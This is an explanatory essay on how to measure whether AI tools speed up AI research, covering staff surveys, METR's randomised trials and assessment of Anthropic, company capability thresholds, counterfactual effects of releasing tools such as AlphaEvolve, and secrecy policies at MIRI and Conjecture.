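Surveys cover real work, including the parts that no benchmark contains. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

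That definition makes a large difference. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes much of what the tools are used for. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey it published in May. It considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

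METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

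Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discusses the later figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It asks Anthropic to define precisely what the company thinks has become faster and by how much. It would also prefer an outside party to survey or interview employees and managers.

### Randomised trials

A trial avoids having to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed the tools had made them faster. The result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it remains good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows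 them down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more time. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

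METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged other developers from taking part.

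To see how much this can distort a result, imagine a developer with ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes five of them ten times faster, and the rest take just as long as before. Doing all ten with AI takes 55 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will measure no speed-up.

Other problems would remain even if every developer submitted every task. Developers who run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, cannot easily say how long one task took. Some did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not equivalent.

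METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. Having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this, but it would make recruitment harder and an effect harder to detect.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether AI systems are improving faster than before. Outside evaluators have usually had little evidence to work with. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten working days to run its own tests.

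METR's evaluators had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

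The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included all developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR estimated that the acceleration was about twofold on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

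A trend alone cannot show why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

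METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica adds that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster.

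These results look modest beside some of the figures from Anthropic itself:

| Measure | What it counts | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Amount of code | 8 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | Self-reported output on projects people would have done anyway | 4 |
| Kwa's calculation, if coding took half the time | Output per researcher | 2.8 |
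| METR's assessment, October 2026 | Rate at which benchmark scores rise | 1.9 |

The speedup is smaller when measured by improvement in models than by code output, as Amdahl's law and Cotra's argument predict. But the estimates are not fully consistent. On Cotra's assumptions, researchers who were four times as productive in March would have made overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a tenfold productivity gain. She mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about twelvefold gains by the autumn. If those reports are right, the tools improved a great deal in half a year. If not, either her formula overstates the labour needed or METR's estimate is too high.

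The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent models Anthropic used internally. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Outsiders who can test only released models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

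In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which reviewed the report, calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold by then.

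### The thresholds companies have set

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add protections or stop. Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would have taken two years "at baseline".

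Anthropic must measure the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, as opposed to more staff or compute, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy explicitly distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, so the fourfold gain in the staff survey would not be enough.

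The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. On November 10, 2026, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, the company announced that it had determined that it had met this threshold. Its reasons were the general pace of its progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

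Waiting for an observed doubling would have meant responding late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admits that it has in the past recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Cotra concluded from METR's November assessment that it had crossed it since then.

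OpenAI and Google DeepMind use other thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it is as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level covers fully automated AI research. It also covers a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, but gives no number for it. Another level is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

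All of these describe a frontier model or the pace of a whole company. A small team with a better scaffold cannot use them to tell whether its own tool matters, so it has to measure the tool directly.

### A test for a small team

The trial below is partly based on METR's design. It suits a small team that does its own AI research, and one person can run most of it.

1. For two weeks, everyone records how many hours go into coding, reviewing, waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. With these shares, Amdahl's law gives the most the tool could achieve by speeding up any one of them.
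2. The team lists its upcoming tasks, including those that nobody wants to do without the tool. For each it writes down how long the task should take and what counts as finished. "Find out whether this change lowers the error rate" is a better task than "write the test script".
3. Once the list is final, a coin toss decides which tasks people do with the new tool. For the others they use whatever they normally use, including other AI tools.
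4. For each task, the team records the days until it has a result it accepts, the hours people spent, and the computing power used. Hours spent on review and later repairs count too.
5. Someone who doesn't know which tasks involved the tool checks the quality of the results.
6. The team divides each task's actual time by its predicted time and takes the average for each group, preferably the geometric mean, so that one disastrous task does not dominate. If the average is 1.0 without the tool and 0.77 with it, the speed-up is 1.3.

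The result will be imprecise. Suppose about two thirds of tasks take between half and twice the predicted time. With 20 tasks in each group, a measured speed-up of 1.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 2.0, so the tool might slow people down. With 100 tasks in each group, the interval is about 1.1 to 1.6. A small team can detect a threefold gain fairly quickly but will need months to confirm a gain of 30%.

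People will be tempted to drop tasks that the coin toss assigns them to do without the tool. The team should report how many tasks in each group people never finished, since a large difference suggests that the measured speedup is too low or too high. If people run several agents at once, time per task is a poor measure of the speedup. The team can instead toss a coin each week to decide whether people use the tool, and count how much work of acceptable quality they finish that week. Tasks that run from one week into the next will make this comparison less reliable.

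The people who built the tool are usually its most skilled users and want it to do well, so at least some participants should be newcomers who are given time to practise before the trial begins. The newcomers' results may be lower than the builders' and closer to what other research groups would experience at first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also recommend tracking safety research separately from research that makes models more capable, since the same tool may help one more than the other.

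When researchers share computers, a trial that gives the tool to only some of them can overstate the speed-up. Those with the tool may submit experiments sooner and push everyone else further back in the queue. That part of their advantage disappears once the whole team has the tool and the queue is equally long for everyone. Comparing how many research questions the team answers per month before and after everyone adopts the tool is cruder but avoids this problem.

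## Estimating what release would change

The counterfactual effect of releasing a tool is the difference between what would happen if the developer released it and what would happen if the developer withheld it. This effect may be small even if the tool makes the developer's own team much faster, because other teams may already have an equally good tool or may soon build one.

Suppose a new agent makes researchers 30% faster than they would be without AI, while the agent they already use makes them 24% faster. Switching makes them only about 5% faster, since 1.30/1.24 is about 1.05. If another company releases an equally good agent six months later, the first release adds that 5% for only six months. After that, researchers would have been just as fast without it.

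### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning to the misuse of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the risk that such models add compared with existing technology, closed models or another reference point. For example, a language model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but this adds little risk if the same information is easy to find on the web.

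Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They also applied the framework to two threats. The first was software that finds security holes. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little to this risk, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement assumed better models would not shift the balance between attack and defence, so it may not hold for the models of 2026. The second threat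 was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Here they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop.

AI research fits this framework only partly. Someone who trains a better model with the help of a programming tool is using the tool as intended, so there is no attacker to describe or defence to strengthen. Kapoor and colleagues also leave out scenarios in which AI takes control, and they acknowledge that their framework weighs neither the benefits of release nor the downsides of withholding a model. Tool developers can still adopt its practice of choosing a reference point explicitly. A company that would otherwise sell access to its tool should compare open release with paid access, whose safeguards can also fail, rather than with complete secrecy.

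### AlphaEvolve and its copies

AlphaEvolve is a useful case because Google DeepMind published the method, kept the code and later sold access. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how the search works. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a program to improve from a database of earlier attempts, and a few others as inspiration.
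2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model answers with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits, then runs and scores the new program. It can begin with easy tests so that poor candidates drop out early.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

Google used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to make occasional, better suggestions. The results were clearly worse when the researchers gave the models the same starting program every time or used only a small model. An outsider's copy of the system should therefore improve as the models on the market improve.

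AlphaEvolve found a short function that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should take a waiting job. Jobs need both processors and memory, so a machine that has run out of one cannot use what it has left of the other. The new function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, or about a day in a three-month training run. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

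AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues write that optimizing such an operation used to take several months and now takes days, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but this had almost no counterfactual effect because software that engineers use later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

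Google DeepMind published an outline of AlphaEvolve's search cycle, an example prompt, the mathematical results and the complete scheduling function. It did not publish AlphaEvolve's code, and it described the new way of dividing up matrices but did not print it. The scheduling function is tailored to Google's own workloads and had been running in its data centres for over a year by the time of the announcement.

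The first copy of AlphaEvolve appeared within a week of its announcement on May 14, 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository for an open version called OpenEvolve to May 15. On May 20, *OpenEvolve* (2025) presented a working program and its first results. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, which its developer described as within 0.04% of AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

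That comparison overstates how well OpenEvolve reproduced AlphaEvolve's result. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358, so OpenEvolve had roughly reached the old record but had not reproduced the improvement. It also needed help from its developer, who changed the instructions to suggest optimization techniques when progress stalled, and from a standard optimization library, which the winning program used to solve the problem.

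Later copies of AlphaEvolve did better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve itself, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open systems that followed it. Sakana AI reports in *ShinkaEvolve* that its system found a new best solution to the circle problem after trying only 150 programs. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, but did substantially worse on a group of problems from mathematical analysis. On two circle problems, their system beat AlphaEvolve even with a small open-weight model, at about a tenth of the cost of leading closed models.

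All these comparisons use mathematical puzzles. Nobody outside Google can test whether a copy would have saved as much in Google's data centres, because the test requires the company's simulator and its records of past workloads. A copy of the search method also does not include the scoring function, and writing a good one can be most of the work.

OpenEvolve appeared six days after the announcement, so people could copy the idea quickly once they had read about it, but we can't infer from this how soon an equivalent would have appeared if Google DeepMind had published nothing. Open tools that evolved smaller pieces of code already existed, and somebody would probably have extended them eventually. But an early version of AlphaEvolve had found the scheduling function at least a year before the announcement, and the open systems that Assumpção and colleagues list as comparable all came after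 it. This suggests that secrecy could have preserved a lead of a year or more.

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for selected customers in December 2025. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced access for all customers on July 9, 2026, almost fourteen months after Google first announced AlphaEvolve. By then customers had several free alternatives, so selling access probably changed less than it would have in 2025. One early customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Measuring how much of that speedup depended on AlphaEvolve would require running a free alternative on the same problem, which Klarna does not report doing.

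### Tools that were open from the start

Other developers release their code at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did so in 2025, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, did the same in March 2026 with a tool called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model that used company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments.

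The design is very simple. An agent may edit one file to improve one score, and each experiment has a fixed time limit. The small model and its training code total 630 lines. Anyone with a coding agent could rebuild the tool from a description, so Karpathy would have withheld little by announcing the results without releasing the code.

Some critics replied that Google, Microsoft and others had automated such experiments for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy called one of those older methods "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, search the internet and learn from previous experiments. But he predicted that every leading AI company would use agents in this way. If so, the release probably made little difference to those companies. The effect is clearer for someone like Lütke, who could use the tool within days without a team to build it.

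### A worked estimate

For a small tool, a developer can make a rough estimate with three numbers:

days gained = *s* × *a* × *T*

Here *s* is the speed-up over existing tools, *a* is the share of AI research that uses the new tool, and *T* is the number of days before an equivalent would have appeared anyway. If a tool makes research 5% faster, 10% of AI research uses it, and an equivalent would have appeared after six months, releasing it brings progress forward by 0.05 × 0.10 × 183, or about 0.9 days.

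Suppose a single leading company keeps a tool to itself and does research 20% faster for a year. It ends the year 0.20 × 365 = 73 days ahead of where it would have been. If that company builds the most advanced models, they arrive up to 73 days earlier. If it is one of four equally productive companies that build on one another's results, the field moves forward by about 18 days.

These figures assume that *s* measures the pace of research as a whole. A trial that measures how much faster people work will give a larger number. On Cotra's assumptions, a 20% gain in labour makes overall progress about 4.8% faster, which reduces the leading company's 73 days to 17. On the same assumptions, the small tool's one day falls to about five and a half hours.

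The inputs are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Someone who expects little from the small tool might choose a 2% speed-up, 1% of researchers and one month, which gives about nine minutes. Someone who expects more might choose 15%, 30% and two years, which gives 33 days. The value of *a* should also reflect how much research people do with the tool rather than how many people download it, since a few large companies may matter more than thousands of hobbyists.

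*T* is usually the hardest to estimate. A developer can check whether similar tools already exist, whether several groups are working on the same problem, and whether the tool depends on anything that others cannot get. A scaffold of a few hundred lines that works with any language model will probably have an equivalent within months, but a tool that depends on private weights or years of internal data may take longer to match.

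The formula leaves out compounding. A day gained now might help researchers build the next tool earlier. If each day gained leads to a further gain of half a day, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two days. If each leads to 0.9 of a day, the total is ten days. If each leads to a full day or more, the total has no limit and the estimate is useless. This is the self-sustaining improvement discussed earlier. A developer who thinks AI research is close to that point should not be reassured by an estimate of one day.

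It also leaves out how a release can inspire others to build similar tools. AlphaEvolve's announcement prompted other people to build tools, some of which soon beat AlphaEvolve on particular problems. A release can therefore make an equivalent appear sooner, which shortens the time the original tool matters but also brings forward many competitors. If the announcement alone would have this effect, withholding the code while publicizing the results could be nearly as harmful as releasing everything.

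Finally, many developers may make the same calculation, and the combined effect of their releases may be large even if each is correct that its own tool would change little. If a hundred developers each release a tool that brings progress forward by a day, the total could be more than three months. It will be less if the tools do much the same job, because researchers who already use one gain little from the next.

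### Who gains

The leading companies already have their own tools, so a free tool would probably help trailing competitors the most. That would narrow the gap between them without necessarily making the most advanced models arrive sooner. If only the leader has the tool, the gap widens. Which outcome is worse depends on whether one worries more about how soon the most capable systems arrive or about how many organizations can build them.

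Outsiders can only guess which tools the leading companies have. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* reports that most of the researchers interviewed thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Companies had to show investors their best work, so secrecy worked against them. Tom Davidson expected this to change once internal AI systems did most of the research, because keeping them private would then protect a company's lead. Google used AlphaEvolve in its data centres for a year before announcing it, which suggests that a tool can stay hidden for longer than a model.

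A release may also help safety researchers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions safety measures for the most advanced models among the things researchers have improved with the tool, but it also describes the tool's regular use in designing Google's next AI chips. It doesn't report how much each kind of work benefited.

Suppose a tool speeds up safety research by a fraction *s* and other AI research by a fraction *c* for *T* days. Safety researchers lose *c* × *T* days because dangerous systems arrive that much earlier, but they also get *s* × *T* extra days of work done. Their net gain is (*s* − *c*) × *T* days, which is zero if the tool speeds up both equally. If safety research becomes 10% faster and other AI research 2% faster for half a year, safety researchers gain about 15 days.

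Even in the first case, lawmakers, regulators and everyone else who needs time to prepare lose almost four days, because the tool does not speed up their work. The calculation also treats every day of safety research as equally valuable. Days near the end may be more valuable, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

### A dispute over "cyborg" tools

Around the end of 2024, a developer and a critic argued about such a release on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The developer had built an interface for language models that let users combine blocks of text into prompts and split the model's answers into pieces that were easier to browse. He or she was deciding whether to publish the code. Both the developer and the critic called the interface a "cyborg" tool, meaning one that helps a person work with an existing model without changing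 the model.

The critic thought that impressive tools attract more people to building AI than they frighten into caution. One capable project could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the people who were frightened would struggle to stop every such project. If nobody advertised what the tools could do, the knowledge would stay mostly with people who had thought hard about AI and were more likely to be careful. The critic therefore wanted safety researchers to have better access to such tools than the public. The critic was unsure how the harms and benefits balanced, and agreed that others would eventually learn what the tools could do, but considered any delay valuable.

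The developer argued that secrecy keeps the public ignorant of what AI can already do. People judge a model by the interfaces they know, so they underestimate it when a much better interface is kept private, and policy falls behind. The developer also thought other people could probably build such a tool. The secret would come out sooner or later, and people would then face abilities they had no chance to prepare for. Finally, the developer argued that safety research consists largely of reading, writing and persuading people, while work on more capable AI consists largely of code and experiments, for which good tools already existed.

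The critic changed the developer's mind on one point, that good tools let people experiment and so make discoveries nobody planned. For example, users found that language models gave better answers when they reasoned step by step, and some years later OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this. The developer concluded that the central question was whether cyborg tools would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. In the next post, the developer discussed sharing and secrecy in general but did not address that question.

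The developer's argument that somebody else would soon publish a similar tool weakens its argument that release would inform the public. If *T* is short, releasing this tool does little harm, but the benefits shrink as much as the harms do.

The argument about coding has also weakened since 2024. Agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, so people there spend more of their time reviewing it and deciding what to try next. An interface that helps people read and think would be useful for both tasks too. The critic's worry about attracting people to AI applies more to a famous product than to an unknown developer's interface, which few people outside the forum would notice.

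The formula can at least show how the disagreement depends on who uses the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool makes its users 10% faster for a year, and that 50 of 1,000 safety researchers and 100 of 50,000 other AI researchers use it. Safety research then gains almost two days of work, and other AI research gains less than two hours. If a company that does a quarter of the world's AI research then adopts the tool for all its staff, other AI research gains about nine days, and the release does safety more harm than good.

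## Finding which part of the work is hazardous

A developer who concludes that a release would do more harm than good may still be able to publish much of the work. A tool consists of code, a method, results and a way of working, and some of these would do far more than the rest to help other people speed up AI research. The developer can use Bostrom's types of information hazard to separate them.

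### One tool, four hazards

Suppose two programmers build an agent that looks for better ways to train language models. Most such experiments fail, so the agent has a language model read the first few minutes of each training run, predict how the run will end and cancel the runs it expects to fail. The programmers get the same results with half the computing power.

Four of Bostrom's types apply to this agent:

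- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Here the data are the code, the prompts and the records of past runs that the programmers used to tune the predictions. Anyone who has them can use the tool the same day.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. For the agent, it is the method in one sentence: let a language model read the start of each run and cancel the ones that will fail.
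- An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially powerful idea, even one that is already public. Researchers have long stopped unpromising runs early, but they also have many other ideas for saving compute. The news that this one halved the bill tells them which to try first.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as the way a firm organizes its work. The two programmers let the agent run overnight and read its report in the morning, and other teams could copy that routine with quite different tools. If people know the two as cautious, their decision to publish also sets an example.

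The types overlap. News that the agent works is also partly an idea hazard, because it shows that such an agent can be built.

### What withholding the code achieves

Suppose another team has 20 ideas for saving compute, including this one, and needs a week to test each. If only this one works and the team tests them in random order, finding it will take 10.5 weeks on average. If the programmers announce their method and result but keep the code private, the team tests that idea first and has a working version after a week. With the code, the team would need a day. The announcement therefore saves the team 9.5 weeks on average, and the code would save less than one more week.

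An announcement that gives the result without the method falls in between. The team still has to search, but it knows there is something to find and is less likely to give up after five failures.

OpenEvolve, the copy of AlphaEvolve that appeared within a week, fits this pattern. But withholding matters more when the details are expensive to rebuild. If the agent's predictions depend on records of 4,000 training runs, a team that understands the method still has to pay for 4,000 runs of its own.

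### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, applied one secrecy rule to most of its research. Under its *2018 Update* (2018), research became "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

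Nate Soares, then the executive director, gave two main reasons. One was that nobody could predict which safety insights would also make AI more capable. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for a result, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety insight of that sort would be harmless to publish. Probability theory is not itself a method for recognizing a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of such methods. MIRI did not know which kind its own insights would be.

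The other reason was that some researchers held back from whole lines of thought because they might lead to something dangerous. These researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside. Under the new rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before publishing it. Soares expected the rule to make research faster overall, but he also expected it to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders.

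In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research the rule was mainly meant to protect had "largely failed", and he could not tell whether the cause was the team's own mistakes, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed by default then. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research (on how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) in late 2020 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. Its January 2024 strategy ranks policy and communications above research. MIRI seems never to have formally repealed the secrecy rule, but it now has less research to apply the rule to.

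During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A potential donor complained that secrecy made MIRI hard to assess, and suggested that it could at least list the type of each dangerous project and the hours spent on it. The employee answered that MIRI didn't publish a complete list of its outputs and spending, but that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason.

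Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails when it's done openly too. But if the theory had a flaw, outsiders had no chance to point it out, and they still can't learn much from what went wrong.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote more detailed rules. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could help make AI more capable, and leaves out anything that is merely embarrassing. It gives five examples of leaks that staff should presume to be hazardous:

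1. code that trains neural networks faster
2. a new technique that does so
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are pure attention hazards, because the technique itself is already public.

Every project gets one of three levels. A coordinator, who is the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to all of them.

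| Level | Who may know | Who may make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, including the coordinator | All project members and the coordinator together |
| Private | Groups named in the project's access document | All project members, with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

A member who wants to let another person into a secret project asks the project leader, and then everyone on the project can object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto even a unanimous choice. Moving a project back to secret requires agreement from the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader, and whoever proposes the move must justify it. The policy advises against moving anything from public to private, because the public cannot unlearn it.

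New projects start as secret if they could conceivably make AI more capable. Anyone may ask for secret status, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.

The lists are short because each additional person makes a leak more likely. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. With five people it would be 77%. The company also preferred to classify whole projects, since staff can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. The drawback is that harmless parts of a secret project stay secret too, unless its members put them on a list of things they may mention.

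One reader of the policy expected unanimous votes and outside reviewers to slow everything down, and worried that a coordinator who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another noticed that the more people know a secret, the more people have to agree to reduce its secrecy, which is odd because a widely known secret is worth less. The policy is much clearer about procedure than about how to recognize a hazard. Beyond the five examples, it leaves that to the project leader and the coordinator.

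The version on Conjecture's website in December 2024 still had the three levels, but it no longer named the researchers the company had considered as outside reviewers. The policy promises a review every quarter, but Conjecture does not seem to have published any. One reader had asked for a progress report after six months and remarked that the company might find it hard to give one without leaking something. It is therefore unclear whether the rules prevented any leaks, or how often secret projects became public.

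### How much of AI research is hazardous

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI safety organization Orthogonal, would put nearly everything in the top two levels. She argued in 2024 that almost any idea about AI is potentially hazardous, because far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and because few results help safety alone. A safe design can usually be made unsafe with a few changes, she argued. Leake also suspects that careful safety researchers are more likely to have already worked out what they need, in which case publishing mostly informs everyone else.

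She thinks researchers should share something only with trusted colleagues unless publishing it would help safety more than capability, however small the effect. She also thinks mentioning an idea that is already public can do harm, because it can reach a few more people who would use it.

Soares takes a narrower position on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He supports this research and guesses that it is not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, so for now secrecy might do more harm than good by stunting the field. But he expects researchers to come across large gains in capability before they learn enough to make a real difference to safety. He would then like them to share results only within a network of organizations that have promised not to use them to build stronger AI. He considers it more urgent to stop people from publishing work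 aimed directly at making AI more capable.

Critics answer that this much caution keeps safety researchers from correcting and building on one another's work. A small circle of trusted people would soon have more material than it could review, and it would miss contributions from people nobody had thought to include. Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905, and could hardly have contributed to physics if only a few professors had been allowed to read it. Meanwhile, people building more powerful AI would keep testing and improving one another's ideas.

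Other critics doubt that ideas are so valuable. They argue that researchers hear about more ideas than they can try, and ignore most of them until somebody shows that one works. If they are right, Leake's rule is too strict for untested ideas, but this objection doesn't apply to a programming tool with a measured gain, because other researchers would already have evidence that it works.

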